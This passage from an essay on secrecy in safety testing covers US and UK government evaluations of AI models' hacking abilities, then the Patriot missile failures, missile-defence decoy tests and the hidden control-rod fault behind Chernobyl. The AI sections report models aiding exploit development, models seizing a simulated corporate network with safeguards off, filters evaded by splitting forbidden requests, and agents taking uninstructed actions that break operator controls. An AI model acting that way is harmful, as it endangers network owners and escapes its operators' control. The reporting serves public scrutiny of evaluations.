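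American models still appear in these evaluations for comparison, sometimes in less detail. In May CAISI reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of its hacking challenges and Opus 4.6 solved 46 per cent. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment doesn't name the strongest American models and gives only their average, which was 28.5 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 17 for Kimi K3. That is enough to rank Kimi K3, but a network owner can't tell from it which American product would be most useful to an attacker. The change may be unrelated to the order, since the assessment was preliminary and CAISI wrote it with a foreign partner.

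CAISI has published weaknesses in Chinese models, which makes it harder to argue that such findings are too dangerous to release. It announced that the safeguards of both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 allowed the models to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The announcement could lead criminals to choose these models, and Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights within days, but the government evidently thought the warning was worth the risk.

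The government may have better reasons to withhold test results for American models. Their developers may have shared them in confidence, and the models are more capable. In one set of 41 tasks, the best American models gained full control of the target 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September the government handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished by the prompt response but wrote that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". By early November the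 administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The government may have trouble defending that refusal in court. Trump's order did not require anyone to classify the framework, so the exemption for classified records may not apply. Agencies normally can't use the exemption for internal deliberations to hide a policy they have already adopted. They could also black out any trade secrets and release the rest. The Pentagon, after all, has published its manual for testing military AI.

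Companies may also be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He was unsure why officials kept it hidden. He did not name the models or his sources.

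Two days later, the NSA said it was not slowing AI and disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause research into breaking encryption (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Outsiders have no test records that would show which account is correct.

In at least one publicly known intervention, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). If officials can keep a model off the market because of a secret test, customers and rival companies need some way to find out whether officials apply the same standard to everyone. Bills before Congress would create a regulator with explicit powers to block dangerous models.

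### The case for publishing and the case for secrecy

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the reported pause in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public comparisons had shown businesses which Chinese models to avoid. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible".

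Senator Budd's argument about Chinese models became much weaker when CAISI resumed publishing three weeks later, but his argument about researchers still applies to the American models. On a close reading, the order lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered and leaves the agencies to decide together when to share assessments with developers. Budd wrote that the director makes the decision about sharing. He cited the Journal for the instruction to CAISI, which suggests that he had to learn about it from the newspaper.

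The software industry also wanted CAISI to have a large role. A week before the Journal's story, OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen it, and in May the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called it the right place for this kind of testing. Companies may prefer a technical office that can't punish them to an intelligence agency with powerful allies.

A secret threshold puts small developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic talk to government testers regularly and can estimate the threshold fairly well, while a start-up may not discover that its model is covered until it has promised customers a release date. Any developer can ask the government in advance whether its model is covered, which reduces the disadvantage, but the procedure for asking is in a framework that the start-up may not have seen.

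The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Some of the secrecy is easy to defend on those grounds. If the NSA puts its own hacking techniques into a benchmark, publishing the tasks would reveal those techniques. Developers could also train a model to score just below a published threshold.

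Companies are unlikely to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed unless they trust the government to protect it. The NSA says foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Officials could also use the aggregation argument, that an adversary can combine individually harmless details into something sensitive, though a short verdict on a model would give an adversary little to combine.

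These reasons justify hiding the tasks, the model's answers and perhaps the exact threshold. They are much weaker reasons for hiding which released models and broad abilities the government tested, and whether a model crossed the threshold.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Three days after the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because the NSA breaks codes, it might want to use a model's dangerous ability as well as warn people about it. Nobody has shown that the NSA has suppressed a result for this reason, but its critics can't rule it out. CAISI, by contrast, has no spies who would benefit from a new way into foreign networks.

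### Who learns from a secret result

The company that built a model is the most likely to hear about its failures. NIST expects its agreements to lead to voluntary product improvements, and the order provides for sharing assessments with developers. But the company needs enough detail to act. If the NSA says only that the model can attack a certain kind of system, and shares the examples only with people who have clearances, most of the company's engineers won't be able to reproduce the problem.

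Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the company fixed anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* uses public evidence to examine how companies respond to outside tests. Researchers can't do the same when both the results and the fixes remain secret.

Rival developers' models may have the same flaw without the developers knowing it. For example, if testers get past one company's filters by splitting a forbidden request into several harmless ones, the same method may work on other companies' models. The government could try it on each model and warn each company privately, which would protect every developer that takes part. This would not help users of models whose developers don't take part, and academic researchers would not be able to look for a general solution.

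People who defend networks usually need the fix for a flaw more than the test result. The order provides for a clearinghouse where agencies and companies find and confirm software flaws and distribute patches. It also asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could work well even if the NSA never publishes a score. But a hospital deciding how many security staff to hire also needs to know how good attackers' tools are getting, and it can't learn that from a patch for a single flaw.

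VandeHei reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration and the companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, and officials feared that China would steal the work.

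In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption and issued specific guidelines. The companies had not expected the warning so soon. OpenAI and Anthropic then said in a joint statement that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

The NSA told people what to do without publishing the mathematics. The same method could work for many test results. But replacing encryption across a large organisation can take years, and banks that might have started in the summer lost several months. Officials had some reason to wait, because even a vague warning would have revealed to other governments that this line of research was promising. Without knowing how close anyone was to an attack, outsiders can't judge whether the delay made people safer.

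Classifying the test results leaves buyers with fewer ways to judge a model. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI before purchase, and a federal department may benefit from that. A private hospital or an allied army has to rely on tests by the developer, by independent testers who have only the public version, or by another government.

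Officials have asked companies to be more open about their own failures. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) is voluntary guidance for cases in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, takes significant uninstructed actions and breaks its operator's controls. Two of its ten practices are notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The same agencies could follow that advice when their own testers find a serious problem in a released model.

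### Britain publishes results for American models

A report from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, shows what a government can disclose. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes tests of two OpenAI models on the institute's hardest cyber range. Both models took over the simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The designers had hardened the network and planted no way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

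The institute also explained why the result might exaggerate the danger. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more initial access than the institute intended. These details matter to a company judging whether its own network is at risk. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

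This result shows defenders that an attacker who has access to such a model and can get around its safeguards might need hundreds of dollars instead of a team of experts. It also shows how fast the models are improving, because no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. Attackers learn that the models are powerful, but OpenAI's own rating had already revealed that.

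UK AISI does not publish all its results straight away. In July, when it released results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it also cited similar internal tests from 2025. It may have other results that it considers too sensitive to release, or that it has promised a company it will keep private.

American officials have less to protect because Britain publishes its test results. China can read the British results for a released OpenAI model whether or not the NSA classifies its own. American secrecy can still work for unreleased models, because outsiders can't test them and may not know they exist.

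## The Patriot missile system and missile-defence test data

Maven and frontier models are too new for outsiders to know what harm secrecy about their tests has done. The Patriot, an air-defence missile system that the US Army first deployed in the 1980s, has a much longer record, and auditors, physicists and a Pentagon advisory board have examined its failures. It resembles military AI because its computer classifies approaching objects and can engage them with little human involvement. But engineers wrote its rules by hand, so they can trace its faults more easily than those of a system that learned from data.

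### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the local air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer.

When a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and looks only in that area, called the range gate. If something appears there, the system treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched the system on, and the computer converted that count into seconds. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as one third can't be written exactly in decimals. The computer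 kept only 24 binary digits, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth it counted.

After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. A Scud travelling at 2,000 metres per second covers 687 metres in that time. Israeli crews had found that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the other percentages below can be calculated from the Israeli figure.

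| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, the Scud was outside it and the system could not track the missile. The battery at Dhahran had passed that point about 80 hours before the attack. GAO's distances are based on a faster Scud than the 3,750 miles per hour given elsewhere in the same report. At 3,750 miles per hour, the final shift would be about 575 metres. The higher speed agrees with GAO's later testimony, and the battery would have failed to track the Scud at either speed.

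The Army had received a warning two weeks before the attack. Engineers had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and run for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf it guarded fixed sites. American commanders refused to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 February.

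The project office confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. But its officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more, and they did not calculate how long a Patriot could run before it failed. The calculation was simple, since a shift of 20 per cent in eight hours, or 2.5 per cent an hour, reaches 50 per cent in 20 hours. On 21 February the office told crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was on its way, but it did not tell them how long was too long. The Dhahran battery had been running since about the day of that message. The new software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack, and Army officials blamed the delay on difficulties arranging wartime transport.

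Even without the software update, an instruction to restart the system every few hours would have prevented the failure. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

There is no evidence that secrecy caused the delay. The Israelis shared their data with the Americans, and the project office wrote a correction within five days and sent a warning through a restricted channel. The warning failed because it left out the one number crews needed. Officials told GAO that they had not thought more detailed guidance was necessary, and they did not blame security rules. As at Oak Ridge, some people understood the hazard while others knew the working conditions, but here nobody had forbidden them to share what they knew.

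Publishing the fault before it was repaired would also have been risky, because Iraq might have tried to time its attacks for batteries that had been running for days. Army investigators had blamed the computer by May 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. GAO published the full calculation in February 1992, when the details could help other engineers and were of little use to an enemy.

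### How many Scuds did the Patriot destroy?

In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. *Placebo Defense* (Mitchell, 2000) describes how this apparent success helped persuade Congress to spend more on missile defence. Funding for national missile defence doubled to more than $800 million in 1992, according to MIT Technology Review's *Postol vs. the Pentagon* (2002).

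The Army then lowered its estimate several times. It claimed a success rate of 96 per cent in March 1991, 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992, according to Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. They had served on a panel that the American Physical Society appointed to examine the dispute. The 59 per cent figure combines claimed rates of 40 per cent in about 16 engagements over Israel and 70 per cent in about 28 over Saudi Arabia, or roughly 26 successes in 44. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* gives 52 per cent instead, probably because the committee counted only the Scuds that the Army thought Patriots had destroyed. The Army also counted a success if a Patriot knocked a warhead off course, away from the area the Patriot was protecting.

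The evidence behind these rates was poor. Without recorders, the Army relied partly on what its crews saw on their screens. A Patriot explodes near its target and sprays it with metal pellets. The computer recorded a probable kill if the Patriot exploded when expected, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the pellets were likely to destroy a warhead. Scuds also broke up as they fell, and crews fired at least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots at debris or false targets.

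Richard Davis, who directed GAO's work on the Army, told Congress in April 1992 that the two main documents behind the Army's 70 per cent claim did not support it. One was a spreadsheet that an Army manager had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself informed. In several cases, crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The other was a study of damage on the ground, which assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found evidence that the warhead had landed, although some units had not looked for any. The study covered only a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia, and a single engineer had visited the sites days or weeks later, often after people had filled in the craters. Davis (1992) also explained in *Operation Desert Storm* that a photograph supposedly showing a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

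The Army replaced the spreadsheet and revised its study. In September, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead in about 9 per cent of engagements, or four Scuds. The Army was highly confident of success in another 16 per cent, but the evidence for those was weaker. GAO concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to know the success rate. Later accounts, such as Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), wrongly took the 9 per cent to mean that Patriots had destroyed only that share of the Scuds.

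### The attempt to classify a critic's article

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began the public dispute with an article in *International Security* in the winter of 1991–92. He used Israeli press reports to compare the damage from Scuds before and after the Patriots arrived. After they arrived, the number of apartments reported damaged tripled and injuries per attack rose by almost half. The difference was not statistically significant, so it did not prove that the Patriots had increased the harm, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96 per cent success rate.

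Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, made the best argument for the Army's claims. He told Congress that a Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses, so the lack of widespread devastation showed that something had stopped the warheads. But some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up or failed to explode properly, and many of the Scuds the Army claimed to have destroyed had landed in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas.

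Postol and his colleague George Lewis then studied television footage of the engagements. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud at high altitude moved about 70 metres between frames. A Patriot's pellets were likely to destroy a warhead only within 5 to 10 metres. The Patriot's explosion left a bright fireball that stayed almost still, so they could measure the gap between the fireball and the Scud in the first frame that showed both.

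That gap can differ from the true miss distance because the Scud may have moved for up to one frame after the explosion. If the Scud travels d between frames and the gap is N times d, the true miss is at least (N − 1)d. Postol and Lewis counted a clear miss only when N was 3 or more, which at high altitude means a miss of at least 140 metres. By Postol's count, all but two to four of roughly 25 attempts missed by hundreds of metres.

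The physicist Peter Zimmerman objected that television would always show the explosion too late and make a hit look like a miss. This could explain a gap of one frame, but not a gap of several. Sullivan and colleagues examined the technical objections and found them "largely wanting". Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) disputed that verdict in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*. However, the footage can show only that a Patriot missed, not that it destroyed a warhead, and Postol and Lewis could score only 27 to 29 of the 44 engagements.

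The Pentagon also tried to treat Postol's article as secret after its publication. Postol had a security clearance and had attended two classified briefings at Raytheon, but he said he had used only public sources. In March 1992 a Defense Department investigator told him in person that the article was classified and that he could lose his clearance if he discussed it in public. Postol complained to a House committee. The Pentagon soon dropped the case because it could not determine whether the article came from classified information or from his own knowledge of physics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Patriot Critic Says Pentagon Attempted to Intimidate Him*. An Army spokesman denied that anyone had tried to intimidate him. Foreign governments could study the same public sources, so silencing Postol would mainly have kept his conclusions from the public.

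The Army had some reason to keep quiet during the fighting. Israelis felt safer because they believed the Patriots worked, which made it easier for their government to stay out of the war. Postol himself told Mitchell there had been a good argument for not revealing the failure then. That reason ended with the war, but the Army still had not released its scores for individual engagements when Sullivan and colleagues wrote in 1999. They noted that no official had asked for a closed session to explain the results.

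Restricted channels helped to fix the weapon. During the war, a team of Israeli experts, with representatives of Raytheon and the US Army, found that the Patriot could not tell a warhead from debris and that its fuse worked badly at high speeds. GAO had full access to the classified studies and could show that they did not support the Army's claims. But Postol's article had started the public debate, and without it Congress might have kept relying on the Army's figures. Committee members worried that soldiers in a future war might depend on the Patriot to stop missiles that it would miss.

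### Shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the defense secretary, judged that eight engagements were successful and the ninth probably was.

Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British aircraft, killing three crew members. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. The board blamed a complex chain of failures and often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

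One fault was in Mode IV, the system for identifying friendly aircraft. A battery sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should return the right reply. The board found that Mode IV had worked very poorly, which was "not exactly a surprise" because the same problem had appeared "in many training exercises". The board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the fault permanently.

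The military therefore knew about the danger before the war but had not acted on it. The board did not blame secrecy. Public attention might have pressed the Pentagon to pay for a repair, but insiders already had a strong reason to want one, since they were the people at risk. The board's summary also did not address whether Britain, whose crews flew near these batteries, had seen the exercise results.

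The second problem was that batteries often lacked information from other radars and command posts. The third was that the Patriot was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people might respond too slowly. In 2003, however, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions while Iraq fired only nine missiles at the defended areas. A system that mistook one flight in 4,000 for a missile would have produced about ten false alarms, more than there were real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing Mode IV and setting aside safe routes for returning aircraft.

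The full report is classified, but the board published a summary of the main faults and its recommendations. A legislator could learn from the summary that the Army had trained operators to trust software badly suited to the war, and a designer of another automated weapon could avoid the same mistake. The summary contains no codes or radar settings that would help an enemy imitate a friendly aircraft.

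### Decoys become secret

Missile-defence tests raise a harder problem, because the details that show whether a test was realistic could also help an enemy defeat the system. The main American defence against long-range missiles uses an interceptor that collides with a warhead in space. An attacker can release balloons alongside the warhead, and they travel at the same speed because there is no air to slow them. The interceptor has to distinguish the warhead from the balloons, mostly by the heat it gives off. A hit is much less impressive if the balloons look nothing like the warhead or if engineers have programmed the interceptor with advance information about the objects it will see.

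Until 2002 outsiders could examine this for themselves. On 14 March that year, the day before a test, the physicists Wright and Gronlund published *Decoys and Discrimination in Intercept Test IFT-8* (2002), a paper on the decoys planned for that test and those used in earlier ones. The Pentagon had already tried to restrict one such analysis. In 2000 Postol wrote to the White House alleging that a contractor had manipulated data from a 1997 test to hide that its software could not pick out a warhead. The Pentagon classified his letter and a previously unclassified, government-sponsored review of the software. According to MIT Technology Review, the reviewers had praised the software, but their data suggested that it would work reliably only if it had advance information on what the decoys looked like. The contractor and the Pentagon denied wrongdoing, and the FBI called the matter a scientific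 dispute. GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) concluded that officials had followed the executive order when they classified the letter, but that does not show that the secrecy was worthwhile.

Around the beginning of June 2002, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told his deputies to classify information about decoys. In the Department of Defense's *Lt. Gen Kadish Special Briefing on Missile Defense* (2002), he explained that the agency was about to begin serious work against decoys and that the equipment it was testing might become part of a working defence. No responsible person, he said, would then tell adversaries how to defeat it. He promised that Congress and other decision-makers would still learn what the system could do through classified channels. In the same briefing, though, he revealed that the latest test had used three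 decoys of different classes and that future tests would include balloons and replicas.

Philip Coyle, who led the Pentagon's test office until 2001, thought the decision came far too early. He expected about 20 more development tests, at $100 million each, before the agency could begin realistic ones, perhaps at the end of the decade. Until then, he wrote, the tests were "not giving away any secrets". The Union of Concerned Scientists (2002) also objected to hiding test details so early.

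Members of Congress argued over the decision at a hearing in July, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Missile Defense* (2003). Representatives Dennis Kucinich and John Tierney, both critics of the programme, said that Kadish's order covered even general information about decoys. They did not trust his promise to keep Congress informed, because the Pentagon had taken more than eight months to give their subcommittee an unclassified report by Coyle on flaws in the tests. The Pentagon did so only after 55 members wrote to the defense secretary, and it still opposed making the report public. Two Republican members, Adam Putnam and Edward Schrock, replied that the subcommittee had received briefings and audits, and that they saw no evidence of an attempt to escape oversight.

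Kadish had a good argument about future threats. An enemy that knew which decoys the interceptor had defeated could build different ones, and the administration was already preparing interceptor silos in Alaska. But his order also covered tests that were too simple to reveal much. In an October 2002 test, the interceptor hit a mock warhead accompanied by three decoys. Engineers had given the interceptor information about the target before the test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense Hits Again*. Analysts believed that the decoys were one large balloon and two small ones, as in March, but they could no longer be sure.

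Outside analysis became harder but did not stop completely. One of the two physicists later published a history of the decoys, *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019). But outsiders could not tell from an announced hit how difficult the test had been. The agency could have disclosed whether the interceptor was given information about the target's appearance in advance, and whether the decoys resembled the warhead, without publishing the heat measurements that an enemy would need to build a better decoy.

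The restrictions have since grown. The Pentagon used to publish the objectives and timing of future missile-defence tests in its annual budget documents, but left them out of the fiscal 2019 budget. Lieutenant General Samuel Greaves, then the agency's director, said the agency needed to protect critical defence information and would announce only what safety notices required, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOD Classifies Missile Defense Flight Test Plans*. Without a published plan, outsiders have more difficulty noticing when the agency cancels a difficult test or replaces it with an easier one. DOT&E still evaluates the system every year, but it listed its fiscal 2024 assessment of missile defence as classified.

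## Reactor test results withheld before the Chernobyl accident

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months, and fallout spread across much of Europe. In late 1983, during start-up tests of two reactors of the same type, including Chernobyl's fourth, engineers had found that the shutdown rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. The operators on duty in 1986 did not know about this effect.

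The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and known as INSAG-7 after the advisory group that wrote it. INSAG-7 reprints a 1991 study by a commission that worked for the Soviet nuclear regulator and had read the designers' letters and the plant's records.

### How a shutdown could raise the power

In the RBMK, a Soviet reactor design, water flowed past uranium fuel in about 1,660 tubes that ran through a stack of graphite. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split nuclei, while water absorbs some of them. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than liquid water, so when more water boiled, the power tended to rise, which boiled still more water.

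Operators controlled the power with 211 rods, each in its own water-filled channel. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons. Most of the rods had a piece of graphite 4.5 metres long hanging beneath the absorber, which kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the absorber. The graphite was shorter than the 7-metre core, so when a rod was fully raised, there were 1.25 metres of water above the graphite and 1.25 metres below.

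The shutdown button sent the rods down at 0.4 metres a second. The absorbers reduced the power at the top of the core as they entered, but the rods' graphite pushed water out of the bottom, so fewer neutrons were lost there and the power rose. The graphite took about three seconds to reach the bottom, while the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

This was normally harmless, because dozens of rods were already partly inserted and their absorbers reduced the power at once. It became dangerous when operators had raised nearly all the rods. The core was so large that its upper and lower halves could behave almost like separate reactors, and a shutdown could then start a power surge in the lower half.

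Soviet engineers used the term "operating reactivity margin" for the absorbing capacity still in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of standard control rods. According to calculations made after the accident, a shutdown had a strong effect when the margin was about 30 rods. With 15, the official minimum, it had only a weak effect in the first six seconds. With seven, it accelerated the chain reaction for the first eight seconds.

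### The Leningrad accident of 1975

On 30 November 1975 an accident destroyed a fuel channel in the first RBMK, at the Leningrad power station, and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. The Soviet commission found this unconvincing, because experts had concluded by 1976 that the reactor's design was responsible. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, called for an additional, faster shutdown system, which the Chernobyl reactor still did not have ten years later.

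The Leningrad operators had also been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the 15-rod minimum entered the rules after the Leningrad accident. The rule was based on that accident, but staff at the RBMK plants were not given the reason for it and thought its purpose was to help them keep the power even across the core. The IAEA found that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident, because the organisations that ran the plants did not exchange such information.

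In May 1983, a KGB officer wrote in an internal report on design weaknesses that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants were the most dangerous in the country (Samoylov, 1983). All three used RBMK reactors.

### The 1983 tests and the designers' letter

In November and December 1983, engineers started up the first reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, and the fourth at Chernobyl. They moved the control rods and measured how the chain reaction responded. At both plants, some rods strengthened the reaction when they began to move down from the top.

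The effect was small. Engineers measure such changes in units of β, the fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay. These late neutrons make a reactor's power change slowly enough to control. If the chain reaction exceeds its steady level by 1β, it can sustain itself without them, and the power can multiply many times in a second. At Ignalina, manual control rods added at most 0.01β, and the 24 emergency rods together added 0.03β. By comparison, turning all the cooling water to steam could add about 5β.

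The Kurchatov Institute still took the result seriously, warning on 23 December 1983 that an emergency shutdown after a fall in power could strengthen the chain reaction and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the control rods, studying how they would behave in accidents, and limiting how many rods operators could fully withdraw in the meantime.

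The institute that had designed the reactor was less concerned. On 2 February 1984 its deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov, sent a letter about the effect to officials and the directors of several plants, including Chernobyl. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published a translation. Cherkashov called the effect "a known phenomenon" and explained that it had never appeared when all the rods dropped together, because some were always partly inserted. He did not mention the 15-rod minimum or say that a shutdown could damage the reactor.

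His letter listed several remedies. Operators would fully raise no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. Engineers would study a longer joint between the absorber and the graphite, which would leave no water below. They could also use rods without graphite or shorten the core by a metre. The IAEA found that the designers had told the plants to expect changes but had not corrected the rods, and that the limits on raising them never took effect. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

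### What the operators knew in April 1986

The information had therefore reached Chernobyl's management, at least on paper, but the operating instructions still did not mention the effect. Dyatlov had reason to blame the designers, since a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for his part in the accident, but the Soviet commission also concluded that operators at RBMK plants did not know that a low margin could disable the shutdown system. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, an industry account, agrees.

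The staff planned to use a maintenance shutdown of the reactor to test whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until diesel generators started. The plant should have done this test before the reactor began commercial operation in December 1983. On 25 April an electricity grid controller delayed the shutdown by about nine hours, and the reactor kept running at half power.

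At 00:28 on 26 April the power fell almost to zero, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. The operators raised more rods to overcome it and restore the power. They reached only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, but went ahead with the test anyway. The margin was down to about eight rods, but the control room had no direct display of it. Engineers calculated the figure after the accident, at another plant, from data on magnetic tape.

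The test began at 01:23:04, and conditions stayed fairly steady for about half a minute. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button for reasons investigators could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms signalled a rapid rise in power. Within another six seconds, instruments showed that at least one fuel channel had burst.

### How the IAEA revised its account

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the accident on an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the operators and did not disclose the fault in the control rods. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) relied on their evidence. The agency's advisers later acknowledged that they had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not looked for another. Nuclear Engineering International observed that Western nuclear experts,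 who were trying to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries, also emphasised human error.

Some Soviet experts knew that the operators were not solely to blame. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who studied RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, sent the institute's director an explanation that blamed the control rods and the effect of steam. He soon wrote to the country's leaders as well. In June the same director chaired two meetings of a scientific council that attributed the accident entirely to the operators. He had a conflict of interest because his institute had supervised the science behind the reactor.

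Outside analysts worked out the missing fact from data that Soviet experts had given the Vienna meeting on the position of the rods and the distribution of power. When they put these data into computer models, some found it hard to reproduce the surge from boiling alone and suggested the rods as another mechanism. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987.

In 1992 the IAEA shifted much of the blame to the design and to Soviet safety regulation. It also found that several of the actions described as violations had not broken any rule.

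| Accusation in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The operators ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor and saved it | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
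| They ran the reactor with too small a margin | True, and more dangerous than the experts had said in 1986 |

The IAEA still criticised the operators, above all for changing the test plan on the spot when the reactor was in a very different condition from the one they had planned. But it called the designers' failure to correct a known fault "reprehensible". Secrecy had kept the hazard from the operators and later helped the designers blame them. The IAEA wrote that its first report would have been different if Soviet experts had revealed the fault in 1986.

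### Would an explanation have prevented the accident?

If someone had explained the effect to the staff at every plant in 1984, the Chernobyl operators would probably have had their best chance to avoid the accident at 00:28, when the power collapsed. They could have left the reactor shut down and given up the test. By the time they had raised nearly all the rods, it was almost too late. The Soviet commission thought that from about 00:30 an emergency shutdown would probably have damaged the core. Operators who understood the danger would have needed a slower way to reduce the power.

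The operators might have ignored a warning. According to the commission, the plant had already run the reactor below the 15-rod minimum for more than six hours on 25 April, although Dyatlov replied that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted rods. But operators are less likely to break a rule if they are told that the shutdown button may destroy the reactor than if they are told that the rule keeps the power even. Feynman had made a similar argument at Oak Ridge when he insisted on explaining the physics to the staff.

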